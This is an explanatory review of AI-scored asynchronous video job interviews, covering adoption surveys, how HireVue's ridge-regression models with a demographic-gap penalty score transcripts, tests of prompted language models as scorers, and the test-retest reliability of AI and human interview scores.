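# AI-scored asynchronous video interviews: reliability, validity and practical value in hiring

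## Recorded job interviews and the terms needed to judge them

An asynchronous video interview (AVI) is a job interview in which the applicant records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Recruiters may watch the recordings later, a computer model may score them, or both. *Asynchronous Video Interviews in Selection* (Brenner, 2019) groups AVIs with telephone interviews and live video calls as substitutes for the face-to-face interview. In the other two, the interviewer and applicant still talk to each other.

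An AI score is the number that a computer model gives to a recorded answer or a whole interview. Employers adopted AI scoring faster than researchers studied it. SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, has said that adoption is widespread but that scientific evaluation and standards have not kept up.

### What the applicant does

A US field experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the format well. Starting in April 2024, the researchers advertised for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They ran the interviews on a commercial platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time. Applicants first sent a résumé and a short form. Those in the recorded-interview groups then learned by email that they had passed the first screening stage and whether AI or the hiring team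 would evaluate their answers. The email also described the interview and included a link to it. Some applicants recorded video and others only audio.

Each applicant answered five questions with examples from their past, and had one minute to practise and up to two minutes to record each answer. For adaptability, applicants had to describe a time when an assignment forced them to change course, including the situation, their actions and the result.

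Other employers use similar settings. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues) draws on a large database of American AVIs. Four of its five authors work at HireVue, which sells AVIs and AI scoring. The interviews typically had five or six questions and allowed three minutes per answer, of which applicants used about one minute and 45 seconds. *How asynchronous video interviews are used in practice* (Dunlop, Holtrop and Wee, 2022) covers 2.55 million answers from 627,999 candidates on an Australian vendor's platform. Most of those interviews had four or five questions, with 30 seconds to prepare and two minutes to answer. Employers rarely let candidates see the questions in advance or re-record an answer. Their settings mostly matched the platform's defaults, so in practice the vendor decides much of what applicants experience.

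### Structured interviews and competencies

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the employer scores the answers on the same scale. OPM's *Structured Interviews*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, adds that the questions come in the same order. The degree of structure in interviews varies, from those where interviewers ask whatever they like and form a general impression to those where even the follow-up questions are fixed. OPM says the benefit of structure is that interviewers with less discretion agree more with one another.

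An AVI makes it easy to ask every applicant for a job identical questions, because no interviewer is there to depart from the script. The drawback is that nobody can ask an applicant to clarify a vague answer. A structured interview also needs standardized scoring. If a recruiter watches the recordings and judges them by general impression, the interview is not structured, even if every applicant answered the same questions.

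Employers usually build the questions around competencies, which are job-related clusters of knowledge, skills and behaviour, such as dependability or problem solving. Liff and colleagues chose the fifteen they judged most useful for entry-level work and grouped them into working with people, working with information, and personality and work style. Very different jobs can require the same competency at different levels, as problem solving does for a customer service representative and a chief executive. On the platform that Avery and colleagues used, each question targets one competency, the system also scores communication on every answer, and the final result is an average between 0 and 5.

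### Recording, AI scoring and live AI interviewers

Vendors and journalists often use "AI interview" for three separate things: recording an interview, scoring it with a model, and holding a live conversation with software.

Human raters (recruiters or trained evaluators) can watch and score every recorded answer without AI. AI scoring uses a model to turn a recorded answer into a number. A live AI interviewer is software that questions an applicant in real time. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (July 2026) describes such systems working through chat, voice or video, and some can ask follow-up questions or rephrase a question the applicant did not understand.

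An AI can conduct a live interview without scoring it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters evaluated the interviews in all three groups. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effect of who asks the questions, but not about how well a model scores the answers.

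Research papers use the abbreviation AVI in two senses. Brenner and Dunlop use it for the asynchronous video interview, whoever scores it, while Liff and colleagues use it for the *automated* video interview, which is an asynchronous interview scored by machine learning. Surveys blur the terms further. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a release from a hiring-software company, the headline figure covers anyone who says an AI interviewed them. But the most common trigger for walking away from a hiring process, at 33%, was a pre-recorded video interview scored by AI with no human present.

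### Where the score enters the hiring decision

Employers mostly use the AVI early, after the application form and before anyone meets the applicant, largely because they have so many applicants. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) reports a mean of 140 applications per graduate vacancy among UK employers. If all 140 applicants recorded five two-minute answers, one recruiter would need more than 23 hours to watch them once. But employers also use AVIs for small groups. The median AVI in the data of Dunlop and colleagues had only ten candidates, few enough for a recruiter to watch every recording in an afternoon.

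An employer can use the model's scores to rank applicants and invite those at the top, to reject everyone below a minimum score, or to advise a recruiter, who sees the score next to the recording. Liff and colleagues describe scores that supplement or replace human ratings.

These uses place different demands on the score. Ranking depends only on the order of applicants, so a model that scores everyone too generously does no harm. When there is a minimum score, the same generosity lets too many people through, and small errors can change the outcome for applicants near the line. When the score is advice, the result also depends on the recruiter, who may ignore it or trust it too much. REC's *Asynchronous video interview assessment tool*, a guide from the UK's recruitment trade body, tells employers to work out where the tool will fit into the hiring process and how it will inform decisions.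 Greenhouse recommends that a recruiter review AI scores before anyone advances or is rejected, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

### How many employers use it

Reliable counts of AI-scored AVIs are hard to find, because most surveys ask about AI in hiring generally. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed the field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. (The text gives 1,908 respondents and the methodology note 1,722.) Larger organisations were more likely to use AI in human resources, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees against 33% of those with fewer than 100. A smaller American survey by the job-board company iHire (2025) found a similar share for recruiting,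 25.9% of 529 employers, up from 14.7% a year earlier. Both recruiting figures include tasks such as writing job advertisements, so the share that scores interviews with AI must be lower.

Vendors' surveys give much higher figures. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) found that 77% of HR leaders used AI weekly or daily, but that counts any use of AI in their work. A Greenhouse poll that Human Resources Director covered in November 2026 is more relevant. Among 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 52% already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year. Growth during 2026 may explain some of the gap with SHRM's 27%. The rest probably comes from who answered and how loosely they understood "AI interview".

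Greenhouse found that 63% of 1,200 American job seekers had faced an AI interview, 13 percentage points more than six months before. This is higher than the figure for employers, which is possible because one person can apply to many employers and large employers interview far more people than small ones.

British graduate recruiters report much less use of AI. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (Institute of Student Employers, 2025) distinguishes automation, where a preset rule passes or rejects a candidate, from AI, which learns from data to rank candidates or analyse video answers. Even in game-based assessments, where AI was most common, only 15% of employers relied on AI alone. However, 62% expected to use AI in recruitment within five years.

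### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on AI scores is reported in two statistical units. The first is the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. If a group's AI scores average 3 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an applicant who scores 3.5 is one standard deviation above average. About 16% of the group scored higher if the scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). Standard deviations also allow comparisons between measures on different scales, such as interview scores and monthly sales.

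The second term is the correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. An r of 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship, and an r of 1 means they have a perfect one, with both rising together. When scores and performance are both expressed in standard deviations, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean will perform, on average, r standard deviations above the mean.

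Take r = .24, the average correlation between AI scores and performance measures that Liff and colleagues found across five organisations. It is easier to grasp as a probability. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, and jointly so, an applicant above the median on the score is above the median in performance with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If interview scores and job performance follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, an applicant with an above-median score has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of being an above-median performer, with the arcsine in radians. To derive this, we can write performance as r times the score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part, with everything in standard deviations. If we plot applicants with the score on one axis and the random part on the other, the points form a round cloud, so every direction from the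 centre is equally likely. Applicants with above-median scores fill one half of the plane, and above-median performers fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π − arccos(r). Dividing that angle by π, the angle of a half-plane, gives the formula.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that an above-median scorer performs above the median | Average performance of the top-scoring tenth, in standard deviations above all applicants |
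|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| .10 | 53% | 0.18 |
| .24 | 58% | 0.42 |
| .32 | 60% | 0.56 |
| .50 | 67% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.75 |

At r = .24, 42 of every 100 applicants with above-median scores are below-median performers. The score is therefore a weak guide to any one applicant, but it can still be useful to an employer with many applicants. The last column shows that hiring only from the top tenth of scorers improves average job performance by 0.42 standard deviations over hiring at random, provided that those applicants accept. These figures are approximate because real performance data are seldom as tidy as the calculations assume. At one of the five organisations, for example, supervisors rated maintenance workers on a three-point scale.

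### The claims behind a score

An employer that relies on an AI score makes a series of claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

The first claim is that the score is consistent. If the same person would get a very different score next month, or on different questions about the same competency, the ranking depends a good deal on luck.

A model could score answers consistently just by giving longer ones higher scores, so the employer must also claim that the score measures something relevant to the job. Liff and colleagues stress that an automated interview is a method that designers can use to measure many different qualities. Good evidence for a communication score therefore provides little support for a dependability score or for another vendor's product. The employer also needs an analysis of the job to know which qualities are relevant.

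Scores must also predict job performance, meaning that people with higher scores go on to do the job better. A score may closely match expert raters' opinions and still fail to predict performance if the experts are poor judges of who will perform well.

The final claim, that using the score improves hiring, depends on what the employer would otherwise do. A score with a correlation of .24 is better than choosing at random, but using it is a loss if recruiters watching the same recordings would have chosen better people, unless the savings in time and money make up for it. A model can also rank only the applicants who agree to record their answers, so if the best candidates drop out at that stage, the employer may end up with weaker hires even if the score predicts performance well.

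## How software turns a recorded answer into a score

Liff and colleagues built the best-documented scoring system from HireVue's interviews and published it in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2024. The software transcribes an applicant's answer, converts the transcript into several thousand numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the AI score. A computer sets the weights so that the scores come as close as possible to the ratings that trained people gave the same answers.

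### The human ratings

For each competency, two psychologists chose past interview questions whose answers would be rated. Both had to consider a question well structured and likely to draw out the relevant behaviour. Fourteen of the fifteen competencies had four to twelve questions and 1,386 to 2,829 answers each. Communication had no questions of its own because raters scored it on all 29,948 answers. The answers came from real applicants, mostly for entry-level jobs, whereas earlier research had often used students or paid volunteers, who have less reason to try hard.

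Raters used a behaviourally anchored rating scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), which describes what an answer at a given level looks like. The adaptability scale covers four behaviours, one of which is seeing the positive side of change. At level 1, the applicant reacts badly to the change and worries about the extra effort. At level 3, the applicant is reluctant at first but comes to see some benefits, and at level 5 the applicant treats the change as a chance to learn. Levels 2 and 4 have only a general description, so raters had to use their own judgement there.

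The thirty raters had little experience rating interviews. Their training began with a session of up to two hours on structured interviews and common rating errors. Before rating each new competency, they had another session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which they scored about five sample answers, compared their ratings and got feedback from an expert. Psychologists call this frame-of-reference training, because it aims to give all raters the same idea of what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Raters who were consistently too harsh or generous got individual coaching.

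Each rater then worked alone on one competency at a time, scoring each answer immediately after watching it. At least one man and one woman rated each answer. Liff and colleagues write that most answers had three raters, but their reported totals give about 2.1 ratings per answer. The model was trained to reproduce the average of those ratings. With so few raters, one unusual rating can move the average a lot.

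### From speech to numbers

A commercial speech-recognition service, Rev AI, transcribed the answers. The researchers then turned each transcript into two sets of numbers.

The first set has an indicator for each word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the word appears in the answer, however often, and 0 if it does not. The adaptability model has 8,407 of these indicators. They are easy to compute, but they ignore word order and context, so "hard" gets the same 1 whether the applicant is talking about a hard surface or a hard decision.

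The second set comes from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that represents text as lists of numbers that depend on context. Answers that describe similar events in different words should get similar lists. The researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa on interview transcripts, meaning they trained it further on a new task, predicting the human ratings of communication. They then took 768 numbers per answer from its final layer.

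Neither set contains anything about the applicant's face or voice. The raters had watched the videos but had instructions to judge only the content of the answer. If a confident manner influenced them anyway, the model can reproduce that influence only where it shows up in the words.

### Ridge regression and the penalty on group gaps

The model is a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

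Here x₁ to xₚ are the numbers that describe the answer, w₀ to wₚ are the weights, and ŷ is the predicted rating. The simplest way to choose the weights, minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, does not work here because the adaptability model has 9,175 numbers for each answer and only 2,829 answers. With more weights than answers, this method can usually match every rating exactly, including the raters' mistakes. The weights then predict ratings for new answers badly, a problem called overfitting.

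Ridge regression reduces overfitting by adding a penalty on large weights. Liff and colleagues also added a penalty on gaps between the average scores of demographic groups. Their weights minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ² + βG

where yᵢ is the average human rating of answer i, and λ and β are settings that the developers choose. If both are 0, this is ordinary regression. A large λ pushes every weight towards zero and every score towards the average. G measures the group gaps. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between two groups' average scores, added up over all the pairs of groups that the developers compare, such as women with men.

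The group penalty came from a HireVue team. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) explain why leaving gender and race out of the data is not enough. If managers give men lower ratings, the phrase "my husband" helps a model predict the ratings because most people who say it are women, even though it has nothing to do with their work. One remedy is to delete words that widen the score gap between groups and add little accuracy. The team found that the penalty worked better than an automated version of this remedy on AVIs. They ruled out adjusting scores separately for each group, because in American hiring that would hold applicants to different standards by race or sex. The penalty uses group membership only during training, and the same weights then apply to everyone.

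To calculate the penalty, developers need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Liff and colleagues did not have this information for the training answers, so they used software that guessed gender, race and age from a still image of the video. In an earlier study, this software guessed gender correctly for 99% of people, race for 87% and age for 91%. The developers therefore used images of faces to build the model, although the model does not use them to score anyone.

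Two psychologists decided how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps by comparing the results at different values of β. They chose values ranging from 0.1, for composure and dependability, to 7, for communication.

### A worked example

Suppose a model for adaptability uses only three word indicators, for "adjusted", "learned" and "husband". It is trained on eight answers, one for each possible combination of the words. Four men gave the answers without "husband", and four women gave the answers with it. Raters gave a 2 to the answer with none of the words. They added two points for "adjusted" and one for "learned", and took off one for "husband", perhaps because they were harder on women.

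Because the answers cover every combination, the effects of the three words do not overlap and each weight has a simple formula. Let b be the number of points that a word adds to the human rating. Each word appears in half of the answers, so its indicator is always ½ away from its average, and the squared distances add up to 8 × ¼ = 2. The part of the objective that depends on the word's weight w is then

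2(w − b)² + λw²

This is smallest at w = 2b/(2 + λ). The weight equals b when λ is 0 and half of b when λ is 2.

The men and women used the other two words equally often, so the gap between their average scores is the size of the weight on "husband". The group penalty therefore adds βw² to the expression for "husband" only, and the weight on that word becomes 2b/(2 + λ + β).

| Word | No penalties | λ = 2 | λ = 2 and β = 4 |
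|---|---|---|---|
| adjusted | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| learned | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| husband | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

With λ = 2 and no group penalty, a man who uses both "adjusted" and "learned" scores 4.0, and a woman who uses the same two words scores 3.5. The group penalty changes these scores to about 3.9 and 3.6, which roughly halves the gap. The correlation with the human ratings falls from 1.00 to .98, but in this example that is because the scores no longer fully reproduce an unfair deduction in those ratings. The penalty would have shrunk the weight on "husband" just as much if the word really indicated low adaptability, because the calculation uses the size of the gap and ignores its cause.

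The example also shows how ridge regression pulls scores towards the middle. The raters gave the two applicants 5 and 4. In the real adaptability model, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the human ratings, so very high and very low scores are rare.

Liff and colleagues set λ to 1,000 for every competency. If the words were unrelated to one another, a word that appears in half of the adaptability answers would keep about 41% of its weight under the same formula, and a word that appears in 1% of them would keep about 3%. An unusual word on its own therefore hardly changes the score.

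### Ten-fold cross-validation

A model can look accurate on the answers used to train it and still fail on new ones. To check for this, the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the answers for each competency into ten equal parts, trained a model on nine of them and used it to score the tenth. They repeated this until every part had been scored by a model trained on the other nine. The correlation between these scores and the human ratings, which was their measure of accuracy, averaged .66.

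The same procedure helped the researchers choose the type of model. For every competency, ridge regression was at least as accurate as lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and elastic net, which mixes lasso and ridge. The researchers then fitted the final models to all the answers.

This kind of cross-validation is a good test of how well the software scores new applicants, but a weaker test of how well it scores answers to new questions. Most questions had hundreds of answers, so nearly all the answers in a random tenth are to questions that also appear in the other nine tenths. An employer that writes its own adaptability question cannot assume the same accuracy.

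Fine-tuning RoBERTa may also have made the test too easy. The fine-tuning used human ratings of communication, which raters scored at the same time as the main competency. Liff and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test answers out of the fine-tuning. If they did not, the 768 numbers already carried some information about the ratings the model was supposed to predict, and the reported accuracy is too high.

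### Training on ratings instead of job performance

The training data contain no measure of job performance. The researchers compared the finished scores with performance at five organisations, but they did not use the results to change the weights. The model is therefore trained to reproduce the raters' judgements of what makes a good answer, whether or not those judgements are right. If raters favour applicants who tell a well-organised story, the model will give those applicants higher scores too, even for a job where storytelling is useless. Training on more rated answers would make the model match the raters more closely, but it would not correct a mistake that the raters share.

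Developers can also train a model directly on job outcomes. ORCAA (2021), an algorithm auditing firm that reviewed one of HireVue's assessments, distinguished the company's pre-built competency models from its custom ones. HireVue designed the custom models around results that the client chose, such as sales, length of employment or performance reviews. *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments* (Leutner and Aichholzer, 2020), a book chapter about HireVue's system at the time, gives several examples, including a study of the safety of 710 drivers and another of whether 696 retail sales associates stayed for a year.

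They add that this approach works best when many employees do the same job and the employer measures them all the same way. Few employers have thousands of such records, and managers' performance ratings have their own biases. Ratings of interview answers are easier to collect, and many employers can then use the same model.

### Voice and face

HireVue's earlier system used over 6,000 features, according to Leutner and Aichholzer. These included word indicators, categories of words, variation in tone, the length of pauses, and more than 250 measurements of the face, such as a raised brow or a wrinkled nose. The transcripts had 17 to 24 errors per 100 words. For one model, accuracy measured as a correlation was .5632 with words alone and barely higher, at .5644, with both voice and face data added.

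On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. HireVue (2021) says it removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020, and Maurer (2021), writing for SHRM, gives the month as March. HireVue said it did this because language analysis had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments". The 2020 comparison supports this explanation, but it also comes from HireVue.

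HireVue was also under public pressure. About a year before the announcement, the American privacy group EPIC had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. EPIC argued that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue acknowledged the public outcry when it announced the change (EPIC, 2021).

Liff and colleagues had other reasons for leaving out both voice and face. Earlier research had found larger gaps between groups in models that used nonverbal behaviour, some facial-image software was less accurate for people with darker skin, and applicants may object to software that evaluates their expressions.

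Voice and face matter more when the model is meant to measure an applicant's manner. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) describes models that score confidence, engagement and positive emotion from facial movements, head position and voice, without a transcript. The researchers worked at Aspiring Minds, a company owned by the test publisher SHL. They collected 5,845 short videos from 810 job seekers in India, the UK, the US and other countries, and at least five raters scored each video for all three qualities.

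The researchers compared a simple model that used facial movements chosen by psychologists with a deep-learning model that could use any pattern in the data. On applicants outside the training set, the two were about equally accurate for confidence and engagement, with correlations between .66 and .68. Deep learning was better for positive emotion (.65 against .57). Positive emotion scores depended mostly on the face, and confidence scores mostly on the voice.

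This is consistent with HireVue's result, because raters will look at the face to judge whether someone seems cheerful but will mostly follow the story to judge how someone handled a change at work.

### Multimodal systems in 2026

Researchers are still building systems that combine words, voice and images. Wang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *E-AVI*, built one that first lists timestamped observations, such as a pause or a claim the applicant makes, then combines the list with numerical summaries of the recording to predict the ratings. They tested it on RecruitView, a public collection of 2,011 answers by more than 300 people, rated on twelve scales. The system's scores correlated .49 with the human ratings. The correlation fell to .39 without the text, .43 without the audio and .45 without the video. Words were the most useful input, but voice and image helped too, unlike in HireVue's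 comparison. One likely reason is that RecruitView's ratings cover personality and speaking skills as well as the quality of the answer.

A list of observations also lets a recruiter check what the score is based on. Two people compared 870 of the observations with the recordings and found 81% fully supported, including 90% of those about the text and between 75% and 77% of those about voice and image.

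Small samples make results of this kind hard to trust. In *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability*, Hung, Suen and colleagues (2026) entered a competition that used AVIs from 644 people. Its first task was to predict applicants' own answers to a personality questionnaire. Their system had an average squared error of 0.27, against 0.33 for the organisers' baseline. However, they used the same 64 people to adjust the system and to measure its error. Cross-validation without that adjustment gave an error of 0.34. The 0.27 and 0.34 cover different groups of people, but most of the apparent gain may come from tuning the system to those 64.

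The second task was to sort the applicants into low, medium and high cognitive ability. The system that used the interviews classified 34 of the 64 people correctly. A simple model that used only gender, age, education and work experience got 37 right. Hung and colleagues conclude that the data probably contained shortcuts and warn against treating the result as evidence that software can infer ability from an AVI.

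### Prompting a general language model

A large language model can score answers without any of the training described above. The developer writes a prompt that contains the interview question, the definition of the competency, a description of each level on the scale and the transcript, and asks for a score. This saves the cost of rating thousands of answers first, and an employer can change the scoring guide by editing the text. However, the developer has no λ or β to adjust. Checking whether the scores match expert judgement still requires human ratings.

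Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method by asking several general models for scores, with either no examples or three example videos from the training data. The prompts contained no written scoring guide because RecruitView does not come with one. The researchers also used a second set of interviews, with 101 employees of three hotels in southern China. Human resources staff had rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for GPT-4o (an OpenAI model), the smaller model MiniCPM-o, and the researchers' own system.

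| Method | RecruitView | Hotel interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | −.33 | .31 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | −.24 | .33 |
| MiniCPM-o, no examples | −.11 | .40 |
| MiniCPM-o, three examples | −.18 | .46 |
| MiniCPM-o, fine-tuned on human ratings | .40 | .40 |
| E-AVI | .49 | .60 |

On RecruitView, the prompted models did worse than random guessing. GPT-4o tended to score answers higher when people rated them lower, perhaps because the request for twelve numbers did not make clear what each number stood for. Prompting worked much better in the hotel interviews, where the models gave only one number per answer. With three examples, MiniCPM-o did better than its fine-tuned version. But the researchers tested on only a tenth of the hotel employees, about ten people, so small differences in the hotel column mean little.

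These results are a weak guide to what prompting can do now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The test also left out a detailed description of what a good answer looks like, which is the part of the method that should help most.

### What HireVue says it uses now

HireVue still trains its own scoring models. Its *2025 Explainability Statement*, which it prepared with lawyers and an AI consultancy, describes much the same sequence as the published study. Rev AI transcribes the answer, a language model converts the transcript into numbers, and a model with the group penalty turns those numbers into a score. Training still uses expert ratings of answers to similar questions. HireVue says it does not analyse facial expressions, body language, surroundings or tone of voice.

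The main change is that HireVue now has 19 versions of its language model, RoBERTa, each fine-tuned for a single competency. The published system used one version, fine-tuned on communication ratings, for all fifteen competencies. Liff and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning for each competency as a possible way to make the scores for different competencies more distinct.

The age of the language technology therefore matters when interpreting the evidence. HireVue's 2020 results come from word indicators and word lists, while Liff and colleagues' results come from a language model released in 2019. Both technologies are old by current standards, but the 2019 model is still the basis of a product that HireVue sells to more than 1,100 customers. HireVue's marketing material for its assessments quotes the same range of agreement with human raters as the published study, .55 to .74. Those figures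 come from the design with one shared language model, and the move to 19 models could have raised or lowered them.

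## Reliability: whether the same applicant gets the same score

If an applicant repeated an interview next week, the AI score would probably change. The applicant might pick a different story, sleep badly or mumble a key sentence. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between applicants rather than from accidents like these.

Psychologists treat each score as the sum of a stable part, the true score, and a random error. "True" means only that this part would stay the same over many repeated interviews, and it could still be a poor measure of ability. If errors have nothing to do with true scores, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up, and reliability is the share that is not error:

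reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Nobody can observe a true score, but researchers can estimate this share by measuring the same people twice. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability, because the sets have only the true scores in common.

A reliability estimate depends on what changes between the two measurements. Scoring one recording twice shows only the errors that arise in scoring. Two human raters can disagree about the same answer, but both see the applicant on the same day, telling the same story. A second interview on another day adds differences in the applicant's mood and choice of story and, if the questions change, the luck of which ones the applicant gets. All of these errors matter to an employer choosing between applicants.

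### Scoring the same recording twice

HireVue's published model multiplies numbers derived from the transcript by fixed weights, so the same transcript always gets the same score. This consistency is very limited, because an applicant who interviewed again the next day might still get a very different score.

A large language model can give the same transcript different scores, because it usually chooses each word of its output partly at random. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature parameter to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely word. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing for variation even then, because tiny rounding differences can change the output and companies sometimes update a model without notice.

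Scores seem to vary little between runs. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o scored the same student interviews five times at a temperature of 0. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was .98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Newer models were a little less consistent on general test questions in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). When the researchers connected to GPT 5.3, GPT 5.4 and Claude Haiku directly through software, run-to-run consistency ranged from 84.6% to 99.8%, depending on the model and the test. Consistency was usually lower in the chat window, and GPT 5.4's fell from 95.9% to 77.5% on one test of common-sense reasoning. A recruiter who pastes transcripts into a chatbot may therefore get less consistent scores than a vendor whose software uses the same model directly.

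Rewording a prompt is a bigger problem than running the same prompt again. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate excerpts from research interviews, then tried two reworded versions of each prompt. Agreement with the typical human rating was .71 and .67 with the reworded prompts, both lower than with the original. An employer that edits its scoring guide should expect some scores to change even if the guide's meaning stays the same.

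The applicant's wording can also affect the decision. For *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had a language model write interview answers in three styles (standard, conversational and concise) that were supposed to contain the same evidence. A language model then decided whether to advance the candidate, reject them or defer the decision. In an early round, Alsayed looked at 27 groups of three answers that an AI check had judged equivalent. All three styles led to the same decision in 23 groups when the model gave numerical scores, and in 25 when it classified the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. In one of the two groups where decisions differed under classification, the answers were about duplicate customer orders, and the model advanced one version and rejected the other two.

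No real applicants took part, and the AI check may have missed differences between the versions. The closest evidence on job interviews is a 2026 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, which Alsayed cites. It found that language models differ in test-retest reliability when they score behavioural interviews.

### Interviewing the same applicant twice

Liff and colleagues searched HireVue's records for applicants who had taken two AI-scored interviews that measured the same competency. Some had reapplied for a job they did not get, and others had applied for several jobs at one or more employers. The average correlation between the two scores was .72. It was highest for communication (.82) and lowest for safety and compliance (.51). The safety result comes from only 393 pairs of scores, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about .43 to .58, so chance alone would not explain the gap.

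The average falls to .68 without communication, which the software scores on every answer in the interview, about five on average. The other competencies usually depend on a single answer. The 181,745 pairs also come from a smaller number of people, because each repeat applicant contributes a pair for each competency. No competency has more than 38,491 pairs.

The median gap between the first and repeat interviews was about ten days overall, and between 7 and 14 days depending on the competency. A few longer gaps, up to 501 days, raise the mean to 43.5 days. After ten days an applicant can easily remember a story and tell it again in nearly the same words, which makes the scores look more stable than they would be with a fresh example. Liff and colleagues do not say how often the second interview repeated questions from the first.

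Many people who apply more than once did not get the job the first time, so the group also probably contains few top scorers. This narrower range of scores lowers the correlation, because it is harder to rank people consistently when their scores are close together. The memory effect raises the correlation, and the data do not show which effect is stronger.

Academic researchers found less consistency in personality scores. For *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues had 99 students record the same mock interview twice, on average 15.6 days apart. For models trained on observers' ratings of personality, the correlation between the two scores averaged .50, ranging from .23 for emotional stability to .70 for extraversion. Different questions or a longer gap don't explain the lower figure, because the questions were identical and the median gap,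 11 days, was close to HireVue's.

One likely reason is the size of the training data. Each of these models learned from 317 to 432 interviews, while HireVue's had at least 1,386 answers per competency. Another is how the models represented language. In an earlier version of the study, the models counted only categories of words, such as words about anxiety, and the average correlations were between .56 and .63. When the researchers added individual words and two-word phrases, they fell to between .48 and .54. People who retell a story change their words more than their subject. HireVue's model uses RoBERTa's numbers as well as individual words, which may make its scores more stable.

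Hickman and colleagues also compared one model's scores from the first interview with another model's scores from the second, where the two models had been trained on different sets of interviews. The correlation was still .66 for extraversion, but only .19 for agreeableness and .05 for emotional stability. An employer that changes vendors, or whose vendor retrains its model, therefore cannot assume that old and new scores for a quality mean the same thing.

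### Human interviewers on different days

Human interviewers are often much less consistent when they see the same person twice. Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2010), studied 2,060 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency who failed the final stage and came back about 1.3 years later. Each time, they had three interviews of about an hour, each with a parallel set of questions and two trained assessors. The correlations between the first and second scores were .30 for questions about past behaviour, .25 for hypothetical situations and .26 for experience and interests. (Liff and colleagues quote the range as .26 to .30, and Hickman and colleagues give .35 for the situational interview, but the original has .25.)

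The two assessors in a room agreed well, with reliabilities from .83 to .90 for their average score. The low correlations over time therefore came mostly from changes in what applicants said and did, or in who assessed them.

| What people repeated | Study | Usual gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-scored interview, competencies | Liff and colleagues | Median 7 to 14 days | .51 to .82 |
| AI-scored interview, personality | Hickman and colleagues | Median 11 days | .23 to .70 |
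| Interview scored by two assessors | Schleicher and colleagues | About 1.3 years | .25 to .30 |
| Written tests for the same agency | Schleicher and colleagues | 1 year | .69 to .81 |

This table doesn't show that software is two or three times as consistent as people, because the applicants were retested after different intervals. An applicant's abilities hardly change in ten days, but in 1.3 years someone in their twenties can take a new job, learn a great deal and become a much stronger candidate. A good interview should then give a different score, yet the calculation counts this real change as error. The agency's applicants had also all failed the first time, and had a long time to forget their answers.

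The gap in time is only part of the explanation. The same agency's written tests had correlations of .69 to .81 after a year, and everyone in that group had also failed the first time. Interview scores seem to be less stable than written test scores, probably because a test has 70 to 100 fixed questions and an interview has a handful of open ones. HireVue could make the comparison with human interviewers much fairer by calculating the correlation separately for applicants who waited a year or more.

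Studies in which different interviewers meet the same applicant are a better benchmark for the .72. Huffcutt, Howes and Weyhrauch (2013), in *Employment Interview Reliability*, combined 125 estimates covering 32,428 people. Average reliability was .74 when interviewers sat on the same panel and .44 when they held separate interviews. Members of a panel hear the same answers, so their scores differ only because they judge those answers differently. In separate interviews, the applicant's answers and state of mind can also change. Highly structured interviews were less reliable than the researchers expected when different interviewers held them separately.

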